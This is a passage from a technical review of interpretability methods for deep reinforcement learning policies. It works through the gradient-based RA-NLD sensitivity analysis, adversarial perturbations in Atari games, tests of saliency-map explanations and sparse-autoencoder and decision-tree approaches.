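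KMAP's sparsity was lower after adversarial training in all four games. Its square is the number of equally sensitive pixels that would give the same sparsity, and this fell from about 2,480 to 4 in Pong and from about 1,475 to 24 in BankHeist. The table has no margins of error and seems to compare one network of each kind per game, so part of the difference could come from chance in training, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a large drop in every game.

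The entropies are much less reliable. For the adversarially trained Pong policy, the sparsity is equivalent to about four pixels, but the entropy is equivalent to more than 5,000. The softmax depends on the absolute size of the values. If they are all far below 1, it gives every pixel nearly the same share, even if most of the values are zero. Adding up twice as many similar states would double the values and lower the entropy without changing the pattern.

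### From many gradients to one direction

The 2024 method, RA-NLD (Robustness Analysis via Non-Lipschitz Directions), uses gradients, so it can detect many small effects that add up. Korkmaz starts from a single state $s$ and takes a step of length $\epsilon$ in some direction $w$, which leads to $\hat s=s+\epsilon w$. The most sensitive direction is the one that maximises

$$\max_a Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s)),$$

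the amount by which the best action after the step beats the action that was best before it. If the old action is still the best, this is zero. For a small enough step it is usually zero in every direction, and its gradient is then no help in finding the best one.

Korkmaz therefore replaces it with a cross-entropy. If $s_g$ is a state near $s$, then

$$J(s,s_g)=-\log\pi(s_g,a^*(s))=\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s_g,a')/T}-\frac{Q(s_g,a^*(s))}{T}.$$

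$J$ is low when the policy still gives the old action nearly all the probability. As $T$ falls, the first term approaches the largest Q-value divided by $T$, so $J$ approaches the difference above divided by $T$. The gradient of $J$ with respect to $s_g$, taken at $s_g=s$, gives the direction in which the policy moves away from its current action fastest. Huang and colleagues also used a softmax to get useful gradients from Q-values, so RA-NLD resembles their attack so far.

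The new step is to summarise many states with one direction. Let $g_i$ be the gradient in the $i$-th of $n$ states. RA-NLD looks for the vector $z$ of length 1 that maximises the average squared overlap with these gradients:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\langle z,g_i\rangle^2 = z^\top\mathcal{L}(S)\,z,\qquad \mathcal{L}(S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,g_i^\top .$$

Squaring keeps gradients in opposite directions from canceling, as they would in a plain average. The maximum is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $\mathcal{L}(S)$, and it is reached at the corresponding eigenvector, which the matrix stretches without turning. Korkmaz calls this eigenvector the principal non-Lipschitz direction, $\mathcal{G}_S$. It has one number for each input, so it can be drawn in the same format as the screen.

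An example with two pixels and three states shows how this works. Suppose the gradients are $(3,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(4,0)$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac13\left[\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}9.67&0.33\\0.33&0.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are about 9.68 and 0.65. The leading eigenvector is about $(0.999,\,0.037)$, so the policy's main sensitivity is to the first pixel.

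To compare two sets of states, Korkmaz defines the feature correlation quotient. If $R_S(z)$ stands for the average squared overlap of a direction $z$ with the gradients in $S$, the quotient is

$$\Lambda(S',S)=\frac{R_S(\mathcal{G}_{S'})}{R_S(\mathcal{G}_S)}.$$

The numerator measures how strongly the policy responds, in the states of $S$, to the direction calculated from $S'$. The denominator measures the response to the direction calculated from $S$ itself, which is the largest possible, so the quotient is between 0 and 1. If another set of states had the principal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the numerator would be $(9.67+0.67+2\times0.33)/2=5.5$ and the quotient about $5.5/9.68\approx0.57$.

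The quotient compares directions but not overall sensitivity. If every gradient in the second set were ten times as large, the set's principal direction would be the same and the quotient would still be 0.57.

### How much the direction changes

Korkmaz calculated the quotients for policies with standard training in four games, collecting the first set of states over ten episodes. The first column of the next table compares two undisturbed runs of the same policy. The others compare an undisturbed run with one where the policy received perturbed observations. All four perturbation methods use the network to compute the changes. DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net search for a small change that switches the action, while the Nesterov method follows the gradient for several steps with momentum.

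| Game | Undisturbed | Carlini-Wagner | Nesterov | DeepFool | Elastic-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The second table gives the quotients for ordinary image changes.

| Game | Undisturbed | Brightness and contrast | Compression artefacts | Rotation | Perspective | Blur |
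|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The undisturbed runs serve as a control. In Freeway, two of them give almost the same direction. In Pong, the direction from one run gets only half the maximum response in the other, although neither the network nor its input has changed. A near tie between the two largest eigenvalues can't explain this. It could make the principal direction switch from one eigenvector to the other, but both would get nearly the maximum response.

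Compression artefacts in Pong also give a quotient of 0.49, so they had no measurable effect beyond that of rerunning the policy. The two Pong values agree to four decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake. Most of the other disturbed runs have quotients well below the control, and Korkmaz attributes the extra drop to changes in the non-robust features.

The control does not justify that conclusion, because a disturbed policy also plays differently. If it misses every ball in Pong, it sees many screens that are rare in normal play, and the principal direction may change for that reason alone. Two good runs don't show how large this effect is. A simple remedy would be to record the states of one normal run, apply each image change to them, and recalculate the gradients. Similarly, *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) compares how sensitive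 four robot policy designs are to their visual input by testing them all on the same nine states, three from each of three recorded trajectories.

A further problem with rotation is that it moves objects. If a policy is most sensitive to the edges of its paddle, rotation shifts those edges slightly, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison will give a lower quotient even if the policy is still sensitive to the same edges. This may partly explain why, in Freeway, the quotients are 0.14 for rotation and 0.30 for perspective, but 0.87 for brightness and 0.91 for compression. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, because blur leaves the objects in place and still has a quotient of only 0.27.

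The results give only limited support for Korkmaz's suggestion that the quotient could help detect different types of adversarial perturbation. Carlini-Wagner perturbations have the highest quotient of the four methods in Freeway but the lowest in RoadRunner and Pong. In RoadRunner, the DeepFool and elastic-net results are within each other's margin of error.

The quotient also does not closely reflect how much a policy's score drops. In the 2023 experiments, a slight change of perspective made a Pong policy lose nearly all its points. In the 2024 experiments, the quotient for this change is 0.43, close to the 0.49 for two normal runs. If the 2024 policy was as badly affected, it lost almost all its points even though its main sensitive direction changed only slightly more than it does between normal runs.

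Still, if the leading eigenvalue is a tenth of the sum of all eigenvalues, a random direction in 28,224 dimensions has an average quotient of $10/28{,}224$, or about 0.0004. Even the 0.08 for blurred Pong is far above that. Some of the sensitivity apparently persists when the image and the course of the game change, which is consistent with the universal perturbations that work across a whole episode.

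### States that dominate the average

The gradient of the cross-entropy gives more weight to some states than to others. At the original state it equals

$$\nabla J=\frac1T\sum_{a\neq a^*}\pi(s,a)\,\big[\nabla Q(s,a)-\nabla Q(s,a^*)\big].$$

The gradient weights each alternative action by its probability. If the policy gives one action nearly all the probability, the alternatives have almost no weight and the gradient is close to zero, however steeply the Q-values change.

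In a Pong policy with two actions and $T=1$, the alternative action has a probability of 0.5 if the Q-values are tied and 0.17 if they are 1.6 apart, as when the ball is close to the paddle. Because the matrix uses squared gradients, the tied state counts about nine times as much as the other if the Q-values are equally steep in both. With $T=0.1$, it counts about 20 trillion times as much. The 2024 paper does not give the temperature, but its algorithm lists an ordinary softmax, which suggests $T=1$.

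RA-NLD emphasises states where the policy is undecided. Decisions in these states are the easiest to change, so this is a reasonable way to find unstable ones. But a policy can also be undecided because the choice hardly matters, as in Pong when the ball is far away and the action values are nearly tied. KMAP has the opposite emphasis, since it gives no weight to a switch between tied actions. A low temperature brings the cross-entropy closer to the quantity that RA-NLD is meant to maximise, but it also exaggerates RA-NLD's emphasis on undecided states, because the gradient vanishes in every state where one action is clearly ahead.

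A single state with a large gradient can also change the result. Adding a fourth state with the gradient $(0,10)$ to the two-pixel example turns the principal direction from almost horizontal to almost vertical. The new direction's quotient with respect to the original three states is only 0.07. This could explain why two undisturbed runs of Pong differ so much, because one run may happen to include a few more moments when the policy is undecided.

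In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) use a similar matrix for image classifiers but first scale every gradient to length 1, so that each image counts equally. In the original three-state example, this turns the leading eigenvector slightly, to about $(0.999,\,-0.042)$, and lowers the quotient for $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from 0.57 to 0.52. The drawback is that states where the policy hardly responds to anything then count as much as the most unstable ones. Calculating the map with and without scaling would show whether a few states are responsible for it.

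### What one eigenvector leaves out

RA-NLD keeps only the leading eigenvector. This loses little in the two-pixel example, where the largest eigenvalue is 94% of the total. The loss could be much larger with 28,224 inputs, but the 2024 paper does not report the largest eigenvalue's share for that case.

Results from image classifiers suggest that one direction is usually not enough. In *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) applied the same kind of matrix to four intermediate layers of a classifier and needed between 36 and 105 directions, out of 8,192 or 16,384, to account for 95% of the eigenvalue total. Dohmatob and colleagues likewise describe the spectrum of gradient directions as typically long-tailed, meaning that many smaller eigenvalues add up to a substantial part of the total.

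A map could avoid this loss by using the diagonal of the matrix. Each diagonal entry is the average squared gradient for one input, which *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) interprets as that input's importance. In the example, the entries are 9.67 and 0.67. This map includes every direction but no longer shows which pixels have to change together.

The diagonal would also avoid a problem with signs. If $\mathcal{G}_S$ maximises the average squared overlap, so does $-\mathcal{G}_S$, and the software may return either. Korkmaz describes the undisturbed Pong map as positive in the centre of the area where the paddle moves and negative along its boundary. The map for compression artefacts has a similar emphasis "with the signs reversed". That reversal is meaningless because both signs are equally correct. The quotient is the same for either sign, so the problem doesn't affect the tables.

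The sign matters when the image is actually perturbed. Brightening the centre of the paddle's area could switch the action even if darkening it does not. Cui and colleagues therefore try both signs when they use the leading direction to attack a classifier, and keep the one that changes more predictions. They also recalculate the direction after each step, because the network is nonlinear and so the best direction changes as the image does. The leading direction misled their classifier much more often than a random vector did.

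The 2024 paper does not report adding $\mathcal{G}_S$ to a policy's observations and comparing the resulting score with the score under a random direction of the same length. So it remains unclear whether the $\mathcal{G}_S$ directions are high-sensitivity directions by Korkmaz's earlier definition, which requires a sharp loss of reward.

### Steep is not the same as non-Lipschitz

The method's name suggests that the slope of the policy's Q-values is unbounded in these directions. A function is Lipschitz if its slope is bounded. The square root of $x$ is not Lipschitz near zero, because its slope grows without bound there.

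Cui and colleagues prove that neural networks built from the usual parts are Lipschitz. A convolution or fully connected layer is linear, so it can enlarge the difference between two inputs only by a finite factor, and the common step that replaces negative values with zero never enlarges it. These factors multiply across layers. If each of five layers can enlarge a difference at most threefold, the network can enlarge it at most $3^5=243$ times. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives the same kind of product for simple networks that represent policies or Q-values.

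The true limit is usually lower than this product. According to *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021), it is the steepest slope in any region where the network is linear. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) found that lower and upper bounds on this limit both kept rising as a network trained. So a network can become much steeper during training and still be Lipschitz.

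The policy's choice of action jumps at a decision boundary, but so does that of a linear policy that picks the highest-scoring action. "Non-Lipschitz direction" in the 2024 paper should therefore be read as "steep direction". The distinction matters because a finite limit on the slope makes it possible to prove that a small enough perturbation cannot change the action.

### From sensitivity to reasons

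Korkmaz presents RA-NLD as a way to analyse the rationale behind a policy's decisions, and suggests that it could help agents understand that rationale in real time. But a gradient measures how the output would change if an input changed. Whether the input affected an actual decision also depends on how much the input varies during play.

Suppose that a policy prefers "up" to "down" by the margin

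$$(x_1-0.5)+5\,(x_2-0.2),$$

where $x_1$ is the height of the ball and $x_2$ is the brightness of a background pixel that is always 0.2. The gradient is $(1,5)$, so the background pixel dominates the map. Yet the second term is zero throughout normal play, and the policy goes up exactly when the ball is above 0.5. "It went up because the ball was high" explains every decision perfectly, although the policy is five times as sensitive to the background as to the ball.

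The RoadRunner map may be a case of this kind. If the rows the agent cannot visit look the same throughout training, the training objective does not penalise a strong response to them. The policy would then be vulnerable to changes in those rows even though it does not use them to choose between actions. Researchers could check this by multiplying the policy's sensitivity to each pixel by how much that pixel normally varies. In the example above, this would remove the background pixel from the map.

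The same caution applies when the inputs are named quantities. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) averages the size of the gradient for each input of a policy that controls industrial compressed air. It concludes that a few inputs, typically the pressure and the short-term forecast, dominate the policy's decisions. That may well be right, but the gradient also depends on each input's units. Measuring pressure in thousandths of a bar instead of bars would make its gradient a thousand times smaller without changing any decision. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* claims only that a larger score means stronger local sensitivity in the coordinates it measured.

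Some evidence suggests that sensitive directions reflect what a network has learned. The Neural Feature Ansatz is the hypothesis that the averaged gradient matrix closely matches the pattern of weights a layer acquires in training. *K-Inverse-RFM* describes the hypothesis as empirically validated and uses the matrix to strengthen important input features. If the hypothesis held for policies, a leading eigenvector of the matrix would be a good candidate for a learned feature.

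However, the learned weights do not always match the matrix. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) constructs a case in which the two are nearly uncorrelated. Almost all the data are copies of one input, so the average mostly reflects the gradient at that input, but the weights also depend on a few rare inputs that the network has to fit. A policy that spends most of a game in similar states could have the same problem, and its map might then miss features that it uses only in rare but important moments.

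The Pong map doesn't clearly support an explanation in terms of invisible features either. It highlights the area where the paddle moves, which is visible and relevant. A faint brightening in the centre of that area, with darker edges, might just distort the policy's estimate of the paddle's position. The map alone can't show whether this happens, but moving the real paddle could. If the policy responded to the faint pattern as it does to the real paddle in a different position, the pattern would probably be working through that estimate.

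## Tests of whether explanations of decisions hold

An experimenter can test an explanation by changing what it cites and checking whether the decision changes as predicted. Korkmaz needs this kind of evidence to support the claim that explanations in terms of visible objects miss part of what determines an action. Researchers have run a few such tests on policies and many related ones on image classifiers.

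### Three ways for an explanation to fail

Suppose a vehicle's policy brakes when

$$0.6v+0.8n>0.5,$$

where $v$ is 1 if a visible pedestrian is ahead and 0 if not, and $n$ is the strength of a faint pattern that nobody can see. With $v=1$ and $n=1$, the score is 1.4 and the vehicle brakes. If $n$ changes to −1, the score falls to −0.2 and the vehicle drives on, with the pedestrian still in front of it. "It brakes for the pedestrian" predicts braking both times, so the explanation fails.

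The kind of failure depends on when the pattern appears on ordinary drives. If $n$ is 1 whenever there is a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, the explanation predicts every ordinary decision but omits a feature that adds more to the score than the pedestrian does and would by itself stop the vehicle on an empty road.

If $n$ instead stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.52 to 0.68 with a pedestrian and −0.08 to 0.08 without one. The pattern never changes the decision, so the explanation is correct for every drive. It is still too narrow, because it fails once $n$ drops below −0.125, just outside the usual range.

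An explanation can also be unstable. One common method scores each input by multiplying its value by its weight. At $v=1$ and $n=1$, the pedestrian scores 0.6 and the pattern scores 0.8. If the pattern fades to $n=0$, its score falls to 0 and the pedestrian's stays at 0.6. The vehicle brakes in both scenes, which look identical, but the main reason for braking changes from the pattern to the pedestrian. Each explanation is correct for its own scene but unreliable for the other.

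Korkmaz's explanation step is mainly about omission, where an explanation leaves out a feature that affects the decision. Narrowness follows from sensitivity alone and is closer to the guarantee step. Recordings of ordinary drives can't reveal an omission if an imperceptible pattern always accompanies the pedestrian, because "it brakes for the pattern" then fits the recordings as well as "it brakes for the pedestrian". To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to change the pattern without changing the pedestrian, or the pedestrian without changing the pattern.

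Visible features can also lead to wrong explanations of an agent's decisions. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the coin is normally at the far end, so a trained agent's behaviour on all those levels fits the explanation that it is going for the coin. But when experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent still headed for the end of the level.

### Explanations drawn from saliency maps in Atari games

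In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) first counted how often researchers tested what they inferred from saliency maps of game-playing policies. In a pool of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about a policy's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. Forty claims offered an explanation, but only three came with an experiment.

One of the untested claims is that the Pong policy attends to very little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. Another is that the policy may have found a precise series of moves that reliably beats its predictable opponent. If so, "the paddle went up because the ball was high" could be false for reasons unrelated to imperceptible features. Some claims are hard to falsify. One is that a policy noticed a diver in Seaquest but misunderstood it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would refute "misunderstood".

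The three tested claims all held up, and all three describe a weakness:

- A policy for Ms. Pac-Man seemed to have memorised positions, so the experimenters added a pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The policy went past without eating it.
- A Space Invaders policy seemed to favour shooting from the left, which suited the usual formation of ships. When the experimenters inverted the formation, the policy still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.
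- A Seaquest policy seemed not to have learned to surface when its oxygen was low. In further games, it died mostly of suffocation.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using policies they had trained with A2C to play Breakout and Amidar. They compared three kinds of saliency map. Jacobian saliency is the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. Perturbation saliency measures how much the policy's output changes when a small region is blurred, and object saliency measures the change when a whole object is masked with the background colour.

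All three methods change pixels in ways that never occur in the game. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game instead, using software that lets an experimenter set the position of every object. They call a change semantics-preserving if it leaves the relevant concept intact. For example, if a wall of bricks has a tunnel through it, the mirrored wall does too. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, changes only the pixels, so it is a distortion.

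In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall of bricks lets the ball score from behind it. Saliency maps highlighted this gap, which suggests that the policy had learned to aim at it. If so, the gap should stay salient wherever it is. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. The saliency pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together.

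In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The proposed explanation was that the policy used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed number in four ways and following the policy for 1,000 steps. All four changes affected how much reward the policy collected, usually because the player died early. But the score's saliency over time was almost the same as in the normal game. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

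| Displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Jacobian saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | not given |
| Set to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Falling from 3,000 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

The paper's text describes the object-saliency correlations as insignificant for all but one of the four changes, but three are significant by the p-values in its appendix. The discrepancy hardly matters, since even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Some of that correlation may also be an artefact of the analysis, which froze the reward and set the saliency to zero after an early death. This would make the two change together even if they were otherwise unrelated.

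**Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player, suggesting that the policy had learned to respond to nearby enemies. In ordinary play, an enemy's distance correlated weakly with its perturbation saliency (−0.19 to −0.32), and there was little sign of a relationship with object saliency. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else in the game, such as where on the board the encounters happened, may have produced the original pattern.

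None of the three explanations held in full. But in Breakout and in the enemy test, Atrey and colleagues measured saliency, not behaviour. They did not report whether the Breakout policy sent the ball towards the shifted gap. If it did, the explanation would be right and the saliency map would be a poor guide to it. These two results are stronger evidence against inferring explanations from saliency maps than against the explanations themselves, which fits their advice to use the maps for exploring hypotheses.

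The score test measured behaviour, and part of its explanation held. The policy responded to the displayed score, which few people would mention when explaining a move. In ordinary play the score always matches the player's progress, just as the faint pattern may always accompany the pedestrian. Leaving the score out of an explanation of this real policy is an omission, or close to one, although people can easily see the score.

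### Do the maps depend on the network, and are they stable?

The standard tests of saliency maps come from work on image classifiers between 2017 and 2019. The most basic one checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

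Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map however the weights were changed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network. Two methods that multiply the gradient by the input had mixed results. After randomisation, the signs in their maps no longer matched the original, but a viewer could still make out a bird in the map for a bird image.

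*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that many methods produced sensible-looking explanations for a network that identified digits no better than chance. The test is still used, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but a misleading explanation can pass it. The gradient in the earlier example with a constant background pixel would pass because it depends on the network's weights, even though it assigns most of the importance to a pixel that never affects a decision.

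Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested the stability of saliency maps in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* by searching for small perturbations that changed a photograph's map as much as possible without changing the network's label. In one case, the most salient region moved from a truck to a cloud above it. Even random changes of 8 grey levels per pixel, which altered the maps far less than chosen perturbations, left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 most salient pixels before and after. However, the random changes mostly preserved the map's overall shape, so an explanation such as "the truck matters" might still hold even if the exact pixels changed.

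The cause is curvature. If $S$ is the score of the chosen class and $\delta$ a small perturbation, the gradient changes by approximately

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear score, $H$ is zero and the gradient map never changes. The braking rule has the gradient $(0.6,0.8)$ in every scene, even though its decisions are easy to reverse. So the non-convexity in Korkmaz's abstract, which sensitive decisions do not require, matters for unstable explanations of this type.

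Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimised

$$\lVert h(x')-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. The method worked for all six kinds of map they tried, with 100 images each. They could give a picture of a dog the map of a cat while every classification stayed the same and the picture hardly changed.

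They also proved a limit on how far a gradient map can change. Let $p$ and $p_0$ be nearby images with the same output, and scale the gradient to length 1. For a network with smooth units, and provided its gradient never gets too close to zero,

$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface of constant output, $\lambda_{\max}$ is that surface's largest curvature, $C$ depends on the weights, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the network's units bend. With two pixels, the surface is a curve. If it is a circle of radius 0.01, moving a quarter of the way around it covers a distance of only 0.016 but rotates the gradient by 90 degrees. The map would then switch from one pixel to the other.

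Calculating the map with a small $\beta$, which rounds off the bends, largely restored the original maps and made new attacks harder. But the smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that makes the decisions, so it may be more stable without being a more faithful explanation of them.

Ghorbani and colleagues note that an explanation method has not necessarily failed when its map changes. A gradient map shows the network's local sensitivity, and it may be correct both before and after the perturbation, because the fragility is in the network. This supports Korkmaz's claim in that an explanation of one screen may not carry over to another that looks the same. But it also means that the sensitivity can be measured with the right tools.

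According to a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), if a function is fixed only on a surface within the input space, its slopes at right angles to that surface can be anything. If a game's screens lie on such a surface, two policies could agree on every screen the game can show and still have completely different gradient maps. The difference would reflect only how the policies respond to screens that never occur, which may matter to an attacker but does not explain any ordinary move.

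Many saliency maps for policies remain untested. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on saliency maps and notes that most experiments used Atari games. *ARB4WM* reports that attacks shifted the saliency of world-model agents on one frame, but this does not show instability in the sense used here, because the attacks also aimed to disrupt the policy.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) criticises perturbation-based explanations as unfaithful and trains a network to produce better ones. These explanations contrast the features that favour the chosen action with those that favour the alternatives. They are easier to test than a single heat map, because keeping only the features that favour the alternatives should push the policy away from its choice.

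*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applies stability tests to robots that follow instructions, adding noise to image regions that should be irrelevant to the task and measuring how much the action and the map change. Across 1,000 episodes, it also uses altered textures, shapes and patches to test whether the map changes more when the action does. This improves on testing stability alone, because a map that never changed would be perfectly stable but useless. However, the experimenter decides in advance which regions are irrelevant. If the policy uses a faint pattern in one of those regions, noise that destroys the pattern should change the map, and a stability score would wrongly count that change as a fault.

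### From single maps to attention profiles

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* responds to several of these criticisms. It replaces single maps with totals for each object, follows the totals through training, and checks some of the conclusions against behaviour. Its main saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. The share of an object $o$ is

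$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o}R_p^{(k)}(x),$$

where $X$ is a set of 50 screens, $S$ contains the most relevant neurons in the last hidden layer, $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, and the last sum adds up the neuron's relevance over the object's pixels. Suppose one neuron has 70% of the relevance and gets 80% of its own from the ball, while another has 30% and gets 10% from the ball. The ball's share is then $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=0.59$.

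The screens stay the same throughout training, so a change in the profile must come from the network's weights. The edge-detector problem therefore can't explain such changes.

In Breakout, about 60% of the relevance ended up on the bricks for DQN and its variant QR-DQN, which learn Q-values from stored samples, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. If these relevance profiles were right, changing the colour of the bricks should mainly harm DQN and QR-DQN. Their scores fell by nearly 100% at some points in training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

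This is the best evidence from policies that a saliency method can predict which change will harm which policy. A further experiment supports it. With more stored samples, the share on the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN became more vulnerable to the colour change. The effect was less clear for QR-DQN.

A custom version of Pong added a second ball. In one variant, only the first ball brought rewards. In another, the policy also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. The experimenters tested 20 trained policies per variant in 100 trials each, where the policy could reach only one of the balls. The policies mostly went for the ball with the larger share of relevance, and swapping the balls' colours during training did not change this pattern. Even when the second ball brought no reward, it had some relevance, and policies still sometimes went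 for it.

The evidence is weaker in a task where a simulated arm presses one of four buttons. The arm's policy relied heavily on joint-position readings, which suggested that it had memorised where the buttons were. The buttons had significantly more relevance in policies trained with moving buttons. But this compares policies that were trained differently. A direct test would train a policy with fixed buttons and then move them, as with the coin in CoinRun.

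The main limitation for testing Korkmaz's claim is that someone has to label the objects beforehand. A faint pattern has no label, so it has no share in the profile. In custom Pong, three of the four saliency methods put more than 60% of the relevance on the background. The paper treats this mostly as noise and prefers LRP because it gives more weight to the objects. That may be correct, but if policies use invisible patterns in the background, preferring the method that highlights objects would hide the evidence that they do.

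### Looking for explanations inside the network

Other researchers look for features inside the network, then test them by changing it. *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) analysed a CoinRun agent this way. The researchers edited the network based on what they thought its features did, then checked which hazards made the edited agent fail. If removing a feature thought to detect saws makes the agent run into saws but not into other traps, that is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a plausible picture, because it confirms a specific prediction that could have been wrong.

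The same work proposes a diversity hypothesis: policies become easier to interpret when their training environments are more varied. CoinRun generates new levels, whereas a standard Atari game repeats the same few screens. If the hypothesis holds, Atari policies are hard to understand partly because their training is repetitive. Repetitive training might also contribute to their sensitivity to imperceptible features, since a policy that always sees the same screens can rely on incidental details.

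More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which try to separate features that share neurons. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies one to robot policies. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad a=\mathrm{TopK}(z,K),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step calculates the strength of 2,048 features, and the second keeps only the 64 strongest. The last step uses those to rebuild the original vector $h$ as $\hat h$. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible, so each feature should represent something that recurs in the data. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the policy has a separate vector for each patch of the camera image, which helps to locate a feature in the image.

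An autoencoder could reveal the invisible pattern in the braking example. Suppose the network has two neurons, $h_1=v+n$ and $h_2=v-n$, and calculates its score as $0.7h_1-0.1h_2$, which equals $0.6v+0.8n$. Each neuron responds to both the pedestrian ($v$) and the pattern ($n$), but the pedestrian always moves the pair of neurons in the direction $(1,1)$ and the pattern moves it in the direction $(1,-1)$. An autoencoder that found both directions would let a researcher switch off the pattern and see whether the vehicle still brakes. The researcher could also amplify the pattern until it was visible.

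Sparse dictionary learning would find separate features for the pedestrian and the imperceptible pattern only if one sometimes appeared without the other in the data. If they always appear together, the neurons only ever take the values $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$. One feature is then enough to rebuild every vector, and sparsity favours one feature over two. A researcher would probably label that feature "pedestrian", again leaving the pattern out of the explanation, this time of the network's internals. To avoid this, the training data could include perturbed images in which one appears without the other.

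A common way to check labels has the same weakness. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that choose a shape and a bucket, and compares each feature with concepts that people define. It measures precision, the share of cases with an active feature in which the concept applies:

$$\mathrm{Prec}(j,c)=P(c=1\mid z_j>0).$$

If an imperceptible pattern appears only alongside pedestrians, a feature that responds only to the pattern has a precision of 1 for "pedestrian". High precision on ordinary states therefore can't show that a feature represents what its label suggests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features, so two researchers might explain the same decision differently. Intervening on the features could show whether both explanations predict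 the policy's actions.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, that ends in an action. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, trains a tree to imitate a deep policy. The tree plays the game, and the software records which action the deep policy would have chosen in each state the tree reaches. The software adds these examples to the training data and repeats the process, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, as estimated from the deep policy's Q-values.

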